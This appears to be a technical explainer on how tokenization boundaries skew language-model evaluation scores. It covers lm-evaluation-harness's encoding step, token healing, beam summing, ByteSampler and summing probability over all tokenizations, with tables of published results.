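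Wrong continuations were often close to the right ones. The models added a space, skipped a character or chose another wording with the same meaning. In one case the prompt ended with "出现" ("appears"), and the correct next word was "在" ("in"). The tokenizer has a single token for "出现在", so Qwen3-32B wrote "于", another word for "in", instead. If a test of a model's disposition compared an option beginning with "在" to one beginning with "于", the break would lower the probability of the first but not the second, although the two words mean the same here.

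### Why English prompts mostly escape

The convention of attaching each space to the word after it usually prevents this problem in English. If a prompt ends with a complete word and no trailing space, and the completion begins with a space, the prompt ends where a token would have ended anyway. This is why people often advise against ending a prompt with a space.

Punctuation is less safe than words, because a completion can begin with a mark that the tokenizer would have merged with the end of the prompt. This happens with web addresses in ordinary English text. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes "http:" as "http" and ":", but "http://" as "http" and "://", so a prompt that ends after the colon in "http://" splits the second token.

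Chat formats also keep a prompt from ending in the middle of a token, because special tokens separate the user's message from the reply and the tokenizer never merges ordinary text with them. This protection is lost if the evaluator writes the first words of the reply and scores what follows, because the boundary then lies in ordinary text. Base models normally have no chat format, so avoiding the problem depends entirely on where the evaluator ends the prompt.

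Newer tokenizers may weaken the protection that English has. Liu and colleagues proposed a tokenizer that can put several words into one token. If such a tokenizer has a token for " by the way", a prompt that ends with " by the" ends inside that token, even though every word is complete. *Are you going to finish that?* raises this possibility but doesn't test it.

### How an evaluation library finds the boundary

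Evaluators rarely write the scoring code themselves. Many use lm-evaluation-harness, the library from EleutherAI that Biderman and colleagues describe. Its documentation, lm-evaluation-harness' *LM Base Class*, places the space between words in the completion, so that the prompt is "hello" and the completion " world". A function called _encode_pair then turns the two pieces of text into tokens. The GitHub user daniellepintz (2024) reproduces it in a wrapper that connects another kind of model to the library. It has four steps:

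1. Count the whitespace characters at the end of the prompt. If there are any, remove them from the prompt and put them at the start of the completion.
2. Encode the prompt and the completion together, as one text.
3. Encode the prompt alone and count its tokens.
4. Remove that many tokens from the start of the joined encoding, and treat the rest as the completion.

The first step repairs the most common mistake. If an evaluator gives the library the prompt "Answer: " and the completion "D", the library scores " D" after "Answer:". For ordinary option letters, the library therefore always joins the space to the letter. The step can also create a double space if the evaluator has put a space both at the end of the prompt and at the start of the completion.

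The fourth step assumes that the prompt's tokens are also the first tokens of the joined text. This is true whenever the prompt ends at a token boundary. If a token spans the end of the prompt and the start of the completion, the token count is still right for the prompt alone, but it splits the joined text in the wrong place.

GPT-2's tokenizer splits the prompt "http:" into two tokens, "http" and ":". Adding the completion "//" gives "http://", which also has two tokens, "http" and "://". Removing the first two tokens from the joined text therefore leaves an empty completion. The same happens with " processin" and "g", because the joined text has fewer tokens than the prompt, and with "def main()" and ":" in a tokenizer that has a token for "():".

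The library's shared scoring function doesn't check for an empty completion. As of June 2026, the code in the lm-evaluation-harness documentation passes the result of _encode_pair straight to the part of the library that runs the model, so whether an empty completion causes an error depends on that part. In the wrapper from daniellepintz, the scoring loop requires at least one completion token and stops the whole run if there are none. This is inconvenient but safe, because without the requirement the loop would have no log-probabilities to add up and would return a score of 0. That score corresponds to a probability of 100%, so the empty option would beat every other option.

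A longer completion is more dangerous because it raises no error. Suppose the completion is "//example". The joined text is tokenized as "http", "://" and "example", and removing the first two tokens leaves only "example". The scoring loop then appends this to the prompt's own tokens, "http" and ":", so the score is for "http:example" instead of "http://example".

Line breaks can disappear in the same way. Suppose the prompt is "Answer:" followed by a line break, the completion is "D", and the tokenizer has a single token for a colon followed by a line break. The first step moves the line break to the completion. The joined text has three tokens and the remaining prompt, "Answer:", has two, so only "D" is left as the completion. The model therefore scores "D" directly after the colon. The change is the same for every option, but the model receives a prompt that the evaluator didn't write.

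### Joint and separate encoding

The alternative is to encode the prompt and completion separately and join the tokens. *Model Scorers*, in the documentation of another evaluation library, maseval, describes a scorer that works this way and presents it as lm-evaluation-harness's method. But the harness encodes the prompt and completion separately only for encoder-decoder models, in which one network processes the prompt and another generates the output. For the models discussed so far, it encodes the joined text.

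The two methods usually agree when the completion starts with a space, as in the first row below, but differ in the other three rows. The first three rows assume tokenizers that don't add spaces.

| Prompt and completion | Tokens scored with separate encoding | Tokens scored by the harness |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer:" and " D" | " D" | " D" |
| "Answer: " and "D" | "D", after a lone space | " D", after the colon |
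| "http:" and "//example" | "//", "example" | "example" |
| " processin" and "g" | "g" | none |

Encoding the prompt and completion separately never loses text, but it always forces a token break between them. Some tokenizers also add a space before the completion, and *I blame the tokenizer* (2024) describes a workaround for one of them. The programmer puts a globe emoji in front of the completion, encodes the result, and deletes the first two tokens, which are the added space and the emoji. This works because no token in that tokenizer's vocabulary combines the emoji with other text, so the emoji can't merge with the completion.

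The two methods can distort the same option in opposite directions. With the prompt "它是" and the completion "一个群岛", separate encoding scores "一个" after a break that makes it very improbable, so the option's score is too low. If the prompt takes two tokens, the harness removes "它" and "是一个" from the joined text and scores only "群岛" ("archipelago"). This score is probably too high, because it leaves out the factor for "一个" and, in the study's example, Qwen3-32B writes "群岛" after this prompt. An evaluator who compared this option with one that didn't merge with the prompt could get a different winner from each library.

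Joint encoding is still the better starting point for a base model, because it matches pretraining, where developers encode whole documents. The case is less clear for a model that has had further training. *Tokenization Gotchas* points out that popular training frameworks such as axolotl build prompts by joining tokens rather than text. These prompts contain some forced breaks, so separate encoding at the same places may better match the training of a model that learned from them.

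With either method, an evaluator can detect the problem before running the model by checking, for each option, that the tokens of the prompt alone match the first tokens of the joined text. Comparing only the number of tokens isn't enough, since "http:" and "http://" both have two. If the check fails for any option, the margin for that prompt is unreliable. Moving the prompt's last word to the start of every option will often restore a boundary that all the options share.

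## Token healing and conditioning on the prompt's characters

An evaluator can repair a bad boundary manually by moving the prompt's last word to the start of every option. Token healing does something similar automatically by going back one token from the end of the prompt and letting the model choose that token again. *The Art of Prompt Design* (Lundberg and Ribeiro, 2023) presents it as a feature of Guidance, a software library for controlling what language models generate. Later, more thorough methods add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that begin with the prompt's characters, so it no longer matters where the prompt's last token ends.

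### How token healing works

Lundberg and Ribeiro's example uses StableLM 3B, a base model. The prompt is the beginning of a web link and stops after "http:". StableLM's tokenizer, like GPT-2's, has a single token for "://", so a lone colon is evidence that no slashes follow. StableLM continues with a space, which breaks the link. Token healing avoids this in four steps:

1. Encode the prompt.
2. Remove the last token, here ":", and keep its text.
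3. Run the model on the remaining tokens and allow only next tokens whose text begins with the removed text. StableLM's vocabulary has 34 tokens that begin with a colon, including ":" itself and "://".
4. Choose one of these tokens and generate the rest as usual.

A notebook version of the same article includes five random samples from StableLM for each prompt without healing. The model wrote "//" directly after the colon in only one sample when the prompt ended in a colon, but in all five when the prompt stopped before it. With healing, the model also produced a properly formed link from the prompt that ended in a colon.

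Healing can also change the output when the prompt seems to end cleanly. A prompt that ends in "http" has the same problem on a smaller scale, because "https" is a single token and the token "http" is therefore evidence that no "s" follows. All five samples without healing began with "http://", while four out of ten with healing began with "https". About 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens in StableLM's vocabulary are the beginning of a longer token, but most of these cause no trouble in English if the prompt ends with a complete word.

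The simplest case for token healing is a prompt that ends in a space. *Token healing*, a page in the Guidance library's documentation, uses GPT-2 with the prompt "This is a " and the continuation "fine day." Without healing, the prompt ends in a lone space token, and the model has to continue with "fine" (token 38125). With healing, it can choose " fine" (token 3734), the token that GPT-2's tokenizer uses in the full sentence.

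### From generation to scoring

Healing was designed for generation, but the same idea gives a score for a fixed completion. Let x′ be the prompt's tokens without the last one, r the text of the removed token, and c the candidate completion. Step 3 limits the next token to those that begin with r and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The healed probability of the candidate is therefore

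P_healed(c) = P(r + c | x′) / P(r | x′)

The numerator is the probability that the tokens after x′ spell r followed by c and that the first of them begins with r. The denominator is the total probability of all next tokens that begin with r.

If r + c is a single token, the numerator is that token's probability. In the proverb about the kingdom of the blind, GPT-2 gives " one" a probability of 0.98 when the prompt ends with "the". If the prompt ends with an extra space, healing removes it, so r is " ", c is "one", and the numerator is again 0.98. The denominator is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space, which is between 0.98 and 1. The healed probability of "one" is therefore at least 0.98. Without healing, its probability after the space is 5 × 10⁻⁷.

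If r + c takes several tokens, the evaluator can encode the whole text and multiply the probabilities of the tokens after x′. This counts only the canonical spelling, as the usual score does.

The denominator depends on the prompt but not on the candidate. For two candidates c and d after the same prompt, it cancels:

margin = log P(r + c | x′) − log P(r + d | x′)

The invented question about whether the clerk deleted the file shows this. Suppose the prompt ends with "Answer: ", including the space. After "Answer:" without the space, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to " Yes" and 0.20 to " No", and the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space sum to 0.80.

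| | Numerator | Denominator | Healed probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| "No" | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

The margin is the logarithm of 2, or 0.69 nats, with or without the division. An evaluator who only wants a margin can therefore skip the division and score " Yes" and " No" after "Answer:". This is the joined space convention, so for a stray space, moving the space into the completions gives the same margin as healing.

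The denominator matters when the prompts differ. Suppose an evaluator compares the probability of "Yes" after two wordings of a question, both ending with a space. If the tokens that begin with a space have a total probability of 0.80 after one wording and 0.40 after the other, leaving out the denominator would change the difference in log probability by 0.69 nats.

### Where one step back is not enough

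Token healing assumes that only the last token of the prompt is wrong, but Vieira and colleagues give a counterexample. GPT-2's tokenizer encodes the prompt "Hello, worl" as "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". The obvious next letter is "d", but GPT-2 continues with "wide", producing "worlwide".

For the prompt "Hello, worl", healing removes the last token, "l", and requires the next token to begin with "l". The most probable such token after " wor" is "l" itself, so the tokens end up unchanged. To produce the token " world", healing would have to remove " wor" as well, but it removes only the last token. If the prompt had stopped at "Hello, wor", the last token would have been " wor", and removing it would have been enough. The prompt " natural language processin" has the same problem because its last two tokens are " process" and "in".

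Healing can also fail because the removed token is too long. One tokenizer splits the German word *Eigelb* into E·igel·b, with a space attached to the "E". If the prompt ends with " Ei" and the tokenizer encodes that as one token, healing allows only tokens that begin with " Ei". This excludes the canonical sequence, which starts with the shorter token " E".

The usual response is to remove several tokens and let the model spell the removed text again with any tokens that match it. Guidance, by its own description, goes back "one or more tokens". *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* compares against Token Alignment, a more general version, and describes it as the most advanced method of this kind. Because several new tokens can match the removed text, Token Alignment can produce both " world" and " E" followed by "igel".

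The same paper counts *Getting the most out of your tokenizer for pre-training and domain adaptation* among the generalizations of healing. In that work's comparison of tokenizers with 100,000-token vocabularies, one without pretokenization needed about 20% fewer tokens for program code than one with GPT-4's splitting pattern. The first tokenizer's tokens are longer on average, so a prompt has more places to end inside one, and a remedy should matter more.

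Removing more tokens also has a drawback, because each extra one adds another opportunity for the model to generate the removed text with a non-canonical tokenization. It's also hard to know in advance how many tokens to remove. An exact method would consider every possible tokenization of the text and weight each by its probability.

### Summing over the covering

The exact calculation treats the prompt as characters. It asks how probable it is that the model's text begins with the prompt followed by the candidate, given that the text begins with the prompt:

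P(c | prompt) = P(text begins with prompt + c) / P(text begins with prompt)

Each of these two probabilities is a sum over the token sequences whose text begins with a given string. There are infinitely many such sequences, because any of them can be extended. Vieira and colleagues make the sum finite by stopping each sequence at the first token that reaches or passes the end of the string. The probabilities of the sequences in the resulting set, called the covering of the string, add up exactly to the probability that the text begins with the string.

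The tiny tokenizer that learned "he", "the" and "hen" from an invented sample makes this concrete. Suppose a prompt ends with "th". Ignoring the text before it, the covering has four sequences, here with made-up probabilities:

| Sequence | Text so far | Canonical | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | yes | 0.3000 |
| t·h | th | yes | 0.0200 |
| t·he | the | no | 0.0003 |
| t·hen | then | no | 0.0001 |

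The total is 0.3204. Three of the four sequences continue "th" with an "e", and their probabilities add up to 0.3004, so "e" is the next letter with a probability of 94%. (This leaves out the tiny probability of "e" as a separate token after t·h.)

One-step healing gives a very different answer. The tokenizer encodes the prompt as t·h, so healing removes "h" and allows the tokens "h", "he" and "hen" after "t". This excludes the token "the", which has most of the probability. The three remaining sequences have a total probability of 0.0204, and those with an "e" account for 0.0004 of it, or about 2%.

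The covering of "Hello, worl" in GPT-2 contains 36,608 sequences, but the one that ends with " world" has 98.2% of the total probability. The one that ends with " worldwide" has 0.7%. An ordinary prompt forces the model to use a sequence whose last token ends exactly where the prompt does, and the most probable such sequence ranks seventh, with about 0.002%. One-step healing is limited to sequences that begin with the tokens "Hello", ",", " wor". None of the six most probable sequences begin this way, so the sequences available to healing have at most about 0.004% of the probability in total.

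### Beam summing

The covering can grow exponentially with the length of the string, so Vieira and colleagues approximate the sum with a beam search, a method that keeps only the most promising partial results at each step. They call it beam summing. It works through the string one character at a time:

1. Extend every sequence that has reached the end of the current text by all possible next tokens.
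2. Discard every sequence whose text doesn't match the next character.
3. Group the sequences that differ only in an unfinished last token, and keep the K groups with the highest total probability.

Grouping saves a lot of work because a single run of the model gives probabilities for all next tokens, so scoring " world", " worlds" and " worldwide" takes no more runs than scoring " world" alone. The running time grows linearly with the length of the string, and the result is exact when K is large enough to keep the whole covering.

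The researchers tested this on the first 4,000 bytes of a collection of Wikipedia text with four models of between 1 and 14 billion parameters. At every byte, they compared the predicted distribution of the next byte with the one from K = 128. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They also built a scoring version of one-step healing, which is the last row here:

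| Method | Llama 3.2 1B: error | Bytes per second | Phi-4 14B: error | Bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 2 | 0.00025 | 115 | 0.00065 | 21 |
| K = 4 | 0.00006 | 91 | 0.00012 | 19 |
| K = 8 | 0.00004 | 65 | 0.00004 | 17 |
| K = 32 | 0.00004 | 21 | 0.00003 | 8 |
| K = 128 | (reference) | 5 | (reference) | 2 |
| One-step healing | 0.179 | 119 | 0.186 | 21 |

Beyond K = 8, the error barely falls while the speed keeps dropping. The error is measured against the same algorithm with a larger K, so it shows how quickly the approximation settles but would not include any error that all values of K share. Small values probably suffice because these models put most of their probability on a few tokenizations. Vieira and colleagues warn that a model trained with random variation in its tokenization might need a much larger K.

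Healing's error is thousands of times larger. The researchers also measured how many bits per byte each method needs to predict the actual text, where fewer is better. Healing needed 2.1 to 2.5 and beam summing needed 0.53 to 0.76, depending on the model. The researchers concluded that healing isn't a competitive approximation.

This is a harsh test for healing, however, because it requires a prediction after every byte. Most of the prompts therefore stop in the middle of a word, where tokens before the last one are often wrong too. Evaluators seldom end a prompt there, so the result is weak evidence about healing after a stray space or a complete English word.

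### Keeping only canonical sequences

Most of the covering consists of non-canonical sequences. ByteSampler, the method introduced in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, leaves them out and arranges the rest as a tree in which sequences with the same beginning share a branch. In the "th" example, the tree contains only "the" and t·h, and the probability of "e" is 0.3000 / 0.3200, again 94%.

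Decoding and re-encoding a whole sequence to check whether it is canonical would be slow. With byte-pair encoding, a sequence is canonical if every pair of neighbouring tokens is, so the program only needs to check the pairs. For example, the pair t·he fails because the tokenizer encodes "the" as one token. This shortcut doesn't work for some other tokenizers, such as Unigram and WordPiece.

Leaving out non-canonical sequences also keeps the tree small. A byte-pair tokenizer needs to look only a limited distance ahead to decide where a token ends, so the text well before the end of the prompt has only one canonical tokenization. The sequences in the tree therefore differ only in their last few tokens. To find the probability that a text begins with a given string, ByteSampler runs the model on the shared tokens and the few branches, then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences.

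Phan and colleagues have a similar method. The table shows how many tokens the model has to process to handle a random 100-character excerpt, averaged over 10,000 excerpts from the training data of OLMo 2:

| Method | Tokens processed | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 23.51 | 0 |
| Full covering | 2.12 × 10³⁰ | 2.12 × 10³⁰ |
| Phan and colleagues | 72.99 | 49.47 |
| Phan and colleagues, reusing earlier computation | 25.61 | 2.09 |
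| ByteSampler | 24.24 | 0.72 |

About 80% of these excerpts end in the middle of a word, so a typical evaluation prompt should need less extra computation. Generating text one byte at a time takes more computation. ByteSampler produced 37.1 bytes per second with OLMo 2 7B, and the method of Phan and colleagues produced 13.8 with Llama 2 7B, but the comparison uses different models because no model works with both methods.

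The models differ because the two methods make different assumptions about tokenizers. Phan and colleagues' method assumes that the beginning of a canonical sequence is also canonical. This holds for the tokenizers of Llama 1 and 2 and the original Mistral model, but not for most newer ones. OLMo 2's tokenizer, for example, encodes two spaces as one token, but two spaces followed by the digit 0 as three tokens. Two single-space tokens are therefore non-canonical on their own, but they begin a canonical sequence when a 0 follows them.

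ByteSampler handles this by keeping both possibilities until the next characters rule one out. It supports Llama 3 and 4, Qwen, DeepSeek, OLMo, Phi and GPT-OSS, among others, but not Gemma or Kimi K2. Beam summing works with all of these models' tokenizers.

Speed is ByteSampler's main advantage over beam summing. In a test on 10,000 prefixes of 100 bytes each, ByteSampler and beam summing with K = 3 or more had the same average prediction loss, 0.986 nats per byte, but ByteSampler processed 620 bytes per second, compared with 118 for beam summing with K = 3. Beam summing also failed completely on 25.6% of the prefixes with K = 1 and on 1.4% with K = 128, because every sequence it had kept reached a character that no token could match. An evaluator who uses beam summing should therefore check for missing scores, even with a large K.

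### What each method assumes about non-canonical sequences

All three methods claim to be exact or close to it, but they add up different sets of sequences:

- Beam summing makes no distinction between canonical and non-canonical sequences. It keeps whichever are most probable.
- The method of Phan and colleagues requires the sequence to be canonical up to the token before the last. The last token can form a non-canonical pair with the one before it. In the example with "th", this keeps t·he and t·hen.
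- ByteSampler requires the whole sequence that covers the string to be canonical, including the last token.

The three methods would agree if models gave non-canonical sequences zero probability. To measure how much probability they do give, the ByteSampler researchers recalculated OLMo 2's ordinary token-by-token loss after ruling out every next token that would make the sequence non-canonical. The loss fell from 1.056142 to 1.055851 nats per byte in the 1-billion-parameter model, and by even less in the 7-billion-parameter one.

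This test is reassuring but limited, because it measures only the probability of one non-canonical step after a canonical text. A string has a huge number of non-canonical spellings, and the test doesn't add up their probabilities. Vieira and colleagues found that counting them lowers the bits needed per byte, so how much they matter is still in dispute.

When an evaluator uses these methods for scoring, the assumption applies to the completion as well as the prompt. The numerator is the probability that the text begins with the prompt plus the candidate, so ByteSampler requires a canonical tokenization of the joined text. The boundary between the prompt and the completion is no longer a source of error. As with healing, the probability of the prompt is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in a margin.

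### How well the remedies work

*Are you going to finish that?* tested healing and ByteSampler on its repetition task, with prompts that stop inside a token. An answer counted as correct if it completed the divided token. These are the results, in percent:

| Model and text | No remedy | Healing | ByteSampler | Prompt ends between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Chinese | 15.36 | 99.08 | 100 | 93.92 |
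| Qwen3-32B, German | 16.43 | 83.16 | 100 | 89.45 |
| Qwen3-32B, code | 5.05 | 94.09 | 100 | 88.48 |
| Hunyuan 4B (base), Chinese | 16.36 | 97.90 | 100 | 94.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, German | 27.08 | 84.99 | 100 | 88.39 |
| Mistral Nemo, German | 17.83 | 90.70 | 100 | 88.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 5.20 | 99.65 | 100 | 99.23 |

Both remedies can beat the prompt that ends between tokens because their prompt contains one more word of the sentence.

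Healing is weakest in German. The paper doesn't explain this, but compounds like *Eigelb* are probably a cause, since the tokenizer may encode the first part of a compound as one long token but start the whole compound with a shorter one. In Chinese, the token split by the end of the prompt often starts where the prompt's last token does, as when "是" begins "是一个", so backing up one token is enough.

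ByteSampler's perfect scores come from an easy test, in which the model only has to copy the rest of one token from text it has just read. Three of the paper's five researchers also worked on ByteSampler, so an independent test would be useful.

A more demanding test is in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*. The researchers cut 100,000 documents at random characters and checked how often each method predicted the next character correctly. They used two base models, OLMo 2 1B for English and Qwen3 1.7B for Chinese:

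| Method | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 29.5% | 32.8% |
| Healing, one token back | 71.6% | 49.2% |
| Token Alignment, two tokens back | 76.3% | 49.6% |
| Token Alignment, four tokens back | 75.4% | 49.0% |
| ByteSampler | 81.6% | 52.7% |

In both languages, going back four tokens was slightly worse than going back two. The researchers suspect that the model often spells the removed text in a non-standard way, which makes its later predictions worse.

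They also compared probabilities, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. Without a remedy, OLMo 2 needed 6.94 bits per character to predict the English text. With ByteSampler it needed 0.87, nearly the same as the 0.85 it needed when predicting whole tokens from a prompt that ended between tokens. In Chinese, Qwen3 needed 5.47 bits without a remedy and 3.43 with ByteSampler, compared with 3.50 for whole tokens. They left out the backtracking methods because the probability of a particular next character is hard to calculate with those methods.

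The differences also affect longer outputs. The researchers gave a small Qwen3 model programming problems with partial solutions cut off at random points. Its programs passed the tests 56.5% of the time without a remedy, 71.6% with token healing and 82.4% with ByteSampler.

### Healed margins

None of these studies tests healed scores of candidate completions. *Are you going to finish that?* measures only whether the generated text is correct, and says that probabilities are more complex to calculate with healing and ByteSampler. Vieira and colleagues come closest, but they test healed probabilities for the next byte of ordinary text, not for competing answers.

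Token healing can work well for generation and still leave the margins between candidate completions wrong. If a healed model gives the right continuation a probability of 60% when it should give 95%, it will still usually write that continuation, and always will if it picks the most probable one. But with two options, the margin would fall from 2.9 nats to 0.4. For the same reason, moving a space can change a model's confidence without changing its accuracy.

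For margins there is a simpler calculation that avoids most of the difficulty. The evaluator joins the prompt to each option, encodes each joined text as a whole, and adds up the log-probabilities of all its tokens, including those of the prompt. The margin is the difference between the two totals:

margin = log P(encode(prompt + c)) − log P(encode(prompt + d))

Any tokens the two texts share at the start contribute equally to both totals and cancel. The evaluator wants to compare the remaining tokens, even if they begin before the end of the prompt. Comparing the totals gives the same margin as one-step healing when the prompt's other tokens are right and both joined texts continue with a token that begins with the removed text. It also works where one-step healing fails, because the tokenizer finds the canonical sequence for each option, however far back the two sequences differ.

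For example, the prompt "它是" ("It is") could have the options "一个群岛" ("an archipelago") and "群岛" ("archipelago"). If the tokenizer encodes the joined texts as 它·是一个·群岛 and 它·是·群岛, the probability of the shared first token cancels. The margin then compares the probability of "是一个" followed by "群岛" with that of "是" followed by "群岛", both given "它". Scoring only the tokens after the prompt would either force a token break inside "是一个" or leave out "一个".

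This calculation counts one canonical sequence per option, while the exact methods add up every sequence that begins with the option's characters. The results can differ for short options. For example, the exact methods count " Not" and " None" as continuations that begin with " No", so they may give "No" more probability than the evaluator intended. Ending every option with the character that should follow the answer, such as a line break, prevents this.

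## Adding up the probability of all tokenizations of a string

Encoding each option together with its prompt gives the canonical token sequence for the option's text. The model could also produce that text with many other sequences, but the usual score leaves out their probability. This distorts the margin between two options if one loses more probability than the other.

### The marginal probability

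The marginal probability of a string S is the sum of the model's probabilities over every token sequence T that decodes to S:

P(S) = Σ P(T), over all T that decode to S

For a candidate completion, the probability P(T) of each tokenization T is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the prompt's tokens and the earlier tokens in T. The sum includes only token sequences that spell the string exactly, while the covering used in the exact alternatives to token healing also includes sequences that run past the end of the string.

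For "Hello, world" in GPT-2 the sum has the 78 terms that Vieira and colleagues counted. These are four of them:

| Token sequence | Number of tokens | Canonical |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello", ",", " world" | 3 | yes |
| "Hell", "o", ",", " world" | 4 | no |
| "Hello", ",", " ", "world" | 4 | no |
| one token for each character | 12 | no |

GPT-2 gives most of the string's probability to the canonical sequence. The canonical score is a lower bound on the marginal probability, and the difference between their logarithms is the gap:

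gap(S) = log P(S) − log P(canonical sequence)

If the canonical sequence holds 80% of the string's probability, the gap is 0.22 nats. If it holds half, the gap is 0.69 nats.

### Why the exact sum is hard to compute

*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calculates that its own abstract has more than 10²⁶⁷ tokenizations in Llama 2's vocabulary.

Counting a string's tokenizations is easy. A program can draw a diagram with one node for each position in the text and one arrow for each token that fits there, so that every path from start to end is a tokenization. Paths that reach the same position have the same possible continuations, so the program only has to count those once. Adding up the tokenizations' probabilities is harder because a language model's next prediction depends on all the tokens so far. Two paths that reach the same position split the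 same text into different tokens, so the model gives different probabilities to whatever follows, and the program can't merge the paths.

Geh and colleagues prove that computing the exact sum is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a kind of logic puzzle in which true-or-false variables must satisfy a list of conditions. The proof turns the puzzle into a string with one "abc" for each variable and one "d" for each condition. The vocabulary allows "abc" to be cut as a·bc, which stands for true, or as ab·c, which stands for false. They then define a model that gives each "d" a high probability if the earlier cuts satisfy its condition and a tiny one otherwise. The marginal probability of the string is then nearly proportional to the number of solutions. Because nobody knows a fast way to count the solutions, nobody knows one for computing the sum either.

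This worst-case result assumes that a language model can represent any set of conditional probabilities, and its proof uses a model invented for the purpose. It doesn't rule out good approximations for real models and ordinary text. For very short strings, an evaluator could compute the exact total by scoring every tokenization. A string of n characters has n − 1 places to cut, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ tokenizations, or 512 for ten characters.

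### Importance sampling

The simplest way to estimate the sum would be to let the model write freely and count how often it writes S, but for an improbable string almost every attempt would be wasted. Importance sampling draws only tokenizations of S, from a distribution Q that the researcher chooses. It then corrects for the choice by dividing by Q:

P(S) = E[P(T) / Q(T)] ≈ (1/K) × Σ P(Tₖ) / Q(Tₖ)

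E is the expected value over tokenizations drawn from Q, and T₁ to Tₖ are the K tokenizations in the sample. If Q draws a tokenization too often, the division reduces its weight by the same factor. The formula is valid as long as Q can draw every tokenization that has nonzero probability under the model.

The string "cab" from the six-token vocabulary makes a small example, with made-up probabilities:

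| Tokenization | P(T) | Q(T) | P(T) / Q(T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cab | 0.0080 | 0.64 | 0.0125 |
| ca·b | 0.0010 | 0.20 | 0.0050 |
| c·ab | 0.0008 | 0.08 | 0.0100 |
| c·a·b | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 0.0025 |
| Total | 0.0100 | 1.00 | |

If five draws give "cab" four times and ca·b once, the estimate is (4 × 0.0125 + 0.0050) / 5 = 0.0110. This is closer to the true sum of 0.0100 than the canonical score of 0.0080 is. But five draws can also miss "cab". For example, three draws of ca·b and one each of c·ab and c·a·b give an estimate of 0.0055, which must be too low because the true sum can't be less than the canonical score.

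Under the best possible Q, each tokenization's probability would equal its share of the sum, here 80%, 10%, 8% and 2%. Every ratio in the last column would then be 0.0100, and one draw would be enough. Sampling from that distribution requires computing the sum first, so each method approximates the distribution differently.

### Choosing what to sample

Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, used a unigram tokenizer as Q. It gives each token a fixed probability regardless of context, which makes sampling easy, but it often proposes sequences that are very improbable under the language model. They trained their own models on English and German news, drew 128 tokenizations for each test document, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word (lower is better). With plain sampling, the estimate on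 German web text was 220, against 194 for the canonical sequence alone. This estimate was too high, because the true marginal probability can't be lower than the canonical sequence's probability, so the true perplexity can't be above 194.

They improved it by drawing without repetition, always including the canonical sequence, and using the same tokens for a repeated word throughout a document. On Wikipedia text, the average loss for a word was 7.8 at its first appearance, 3.6 when it reappeared with the same tokens, and 16.5 when it reappeared with different ones. These models could copy a token sequence they had just read, but largely failed to recognise the same word when it was split into different tokens.

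Chirkova and colleagues used the language model itself as the source of Q, which works with any tokenizer:

1. Split the string into blocks at spaces and line breaks, so that a block is roughly a word.
2. List the tokenizations of the first block, keeping at most the 128 with the fewest tokens.
3. Use the model to score each one, given the tokens already chosen.
4. Rescale the scores to add up to one, draw one tokenization and append it.
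5. Repeat for the next block. Q(T) is the product of the probabilities of the draws.

If the whole string were one block, this Q would be the best possible, but with several blocks, the procedure chooses each one without using the text that follows it.

Geh and colleagues drew one token at a time, each time keeping only the tokens that fit the remaining text and rescaling their probabilities. Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, tested how closely this kind of Q follows the model. They ranked a thousand tokenizations of each test string by Q and by the model's own probability. The correlation between the rankings was only moderate, averaging between 0.58 and 0.80 depending on the model and string length. They also found that importance sampling often significantly underestimates the sum.

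Pohl and colleagues instead choose tokenizations without the model and use it only to score them, which is much faster than generating them. The summed probability of any set of different tokenizations is a lower bound on the string's total probability, and the bound rises as the set grows. They found that a very large share of the non-canonical probability belongs to sequences that are almost canonical, for example with a single token split in two. An evaluator could therefore score a candidate completion's canonical sequence along with all of these near-canonical ones, and get a bound at least as tight as the usual score.

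### How much probability the canonical sequence misses

Cao and Rimell found that adding up tokenizations made little difference on text like their training data. On English news from the test period, it lowered the perplexity from 22.62 to 22.56. The largest improvement was 1.9%, on abstracts of scientific papers (from 179.2 to 175.9), followed by 0.9% on German web text.

These improvements are smaller as percentages of the loss, because perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A 1.9% improvement in perplexity lowers the loss by 0.019 nats per word, and the loss on those abstracts was 5.19 nats per word, so it fell by only 0.36%. Chirkova and colleagues report their results as percentages of the loss, so the 0.36% is comparable to theirs.

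They tested the smallest GPT-2 model, with about 125 million parameters, and a multilingual model called BLOOM with 1.7 billion. They joined texts into sequences of 800 tokens, used up to 100 sequences from each source, and drew 30 tokenizations per sequence. These are some of the results, in bits per character:

| Model | Text | Canonical score | Gap | Gap as share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
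| GPT-2 | Wikipedia | 1.1076 | 0.0050 | 0.45% |
| GPT-2 | Twitter | 1.9610 | 0.0307 | 1.56% |
| GPT-2 | Transcribed speeches | 1.0234 | 0.0204 | 1.99% |
| BLOOM | Transcribed speeches | 0.9022 | 0.0020 | 0.23% |
| BLOOM | Twitter | 1.7889 | 0.0236 | 1.32% |
| BLOOM | French | 0.8001 | 0.0008 | 0.10% |
| BLOOM | Basque | 1.2432 | 0.0163 | 1.31% |
| BLOOM | C++ code | 0.6053 | 0.0059 | 0.98% |

They report that the gap is no larger than 0.5% in most cases. Of the 16 results, eight are below 0.5%, two are just above it, and six are between about 1% and 2%. The gap depends on the model as well as the text, since GPT-2's gap on the speeches is about ten times BLOOM's. The researchers link larger gaps to non-Latin scripts, languages with little training data, such as Basque, and text unlike the training data. Models also handle randomly chosen tokenizations of the input better in some languages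 than in others, which *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) examines.

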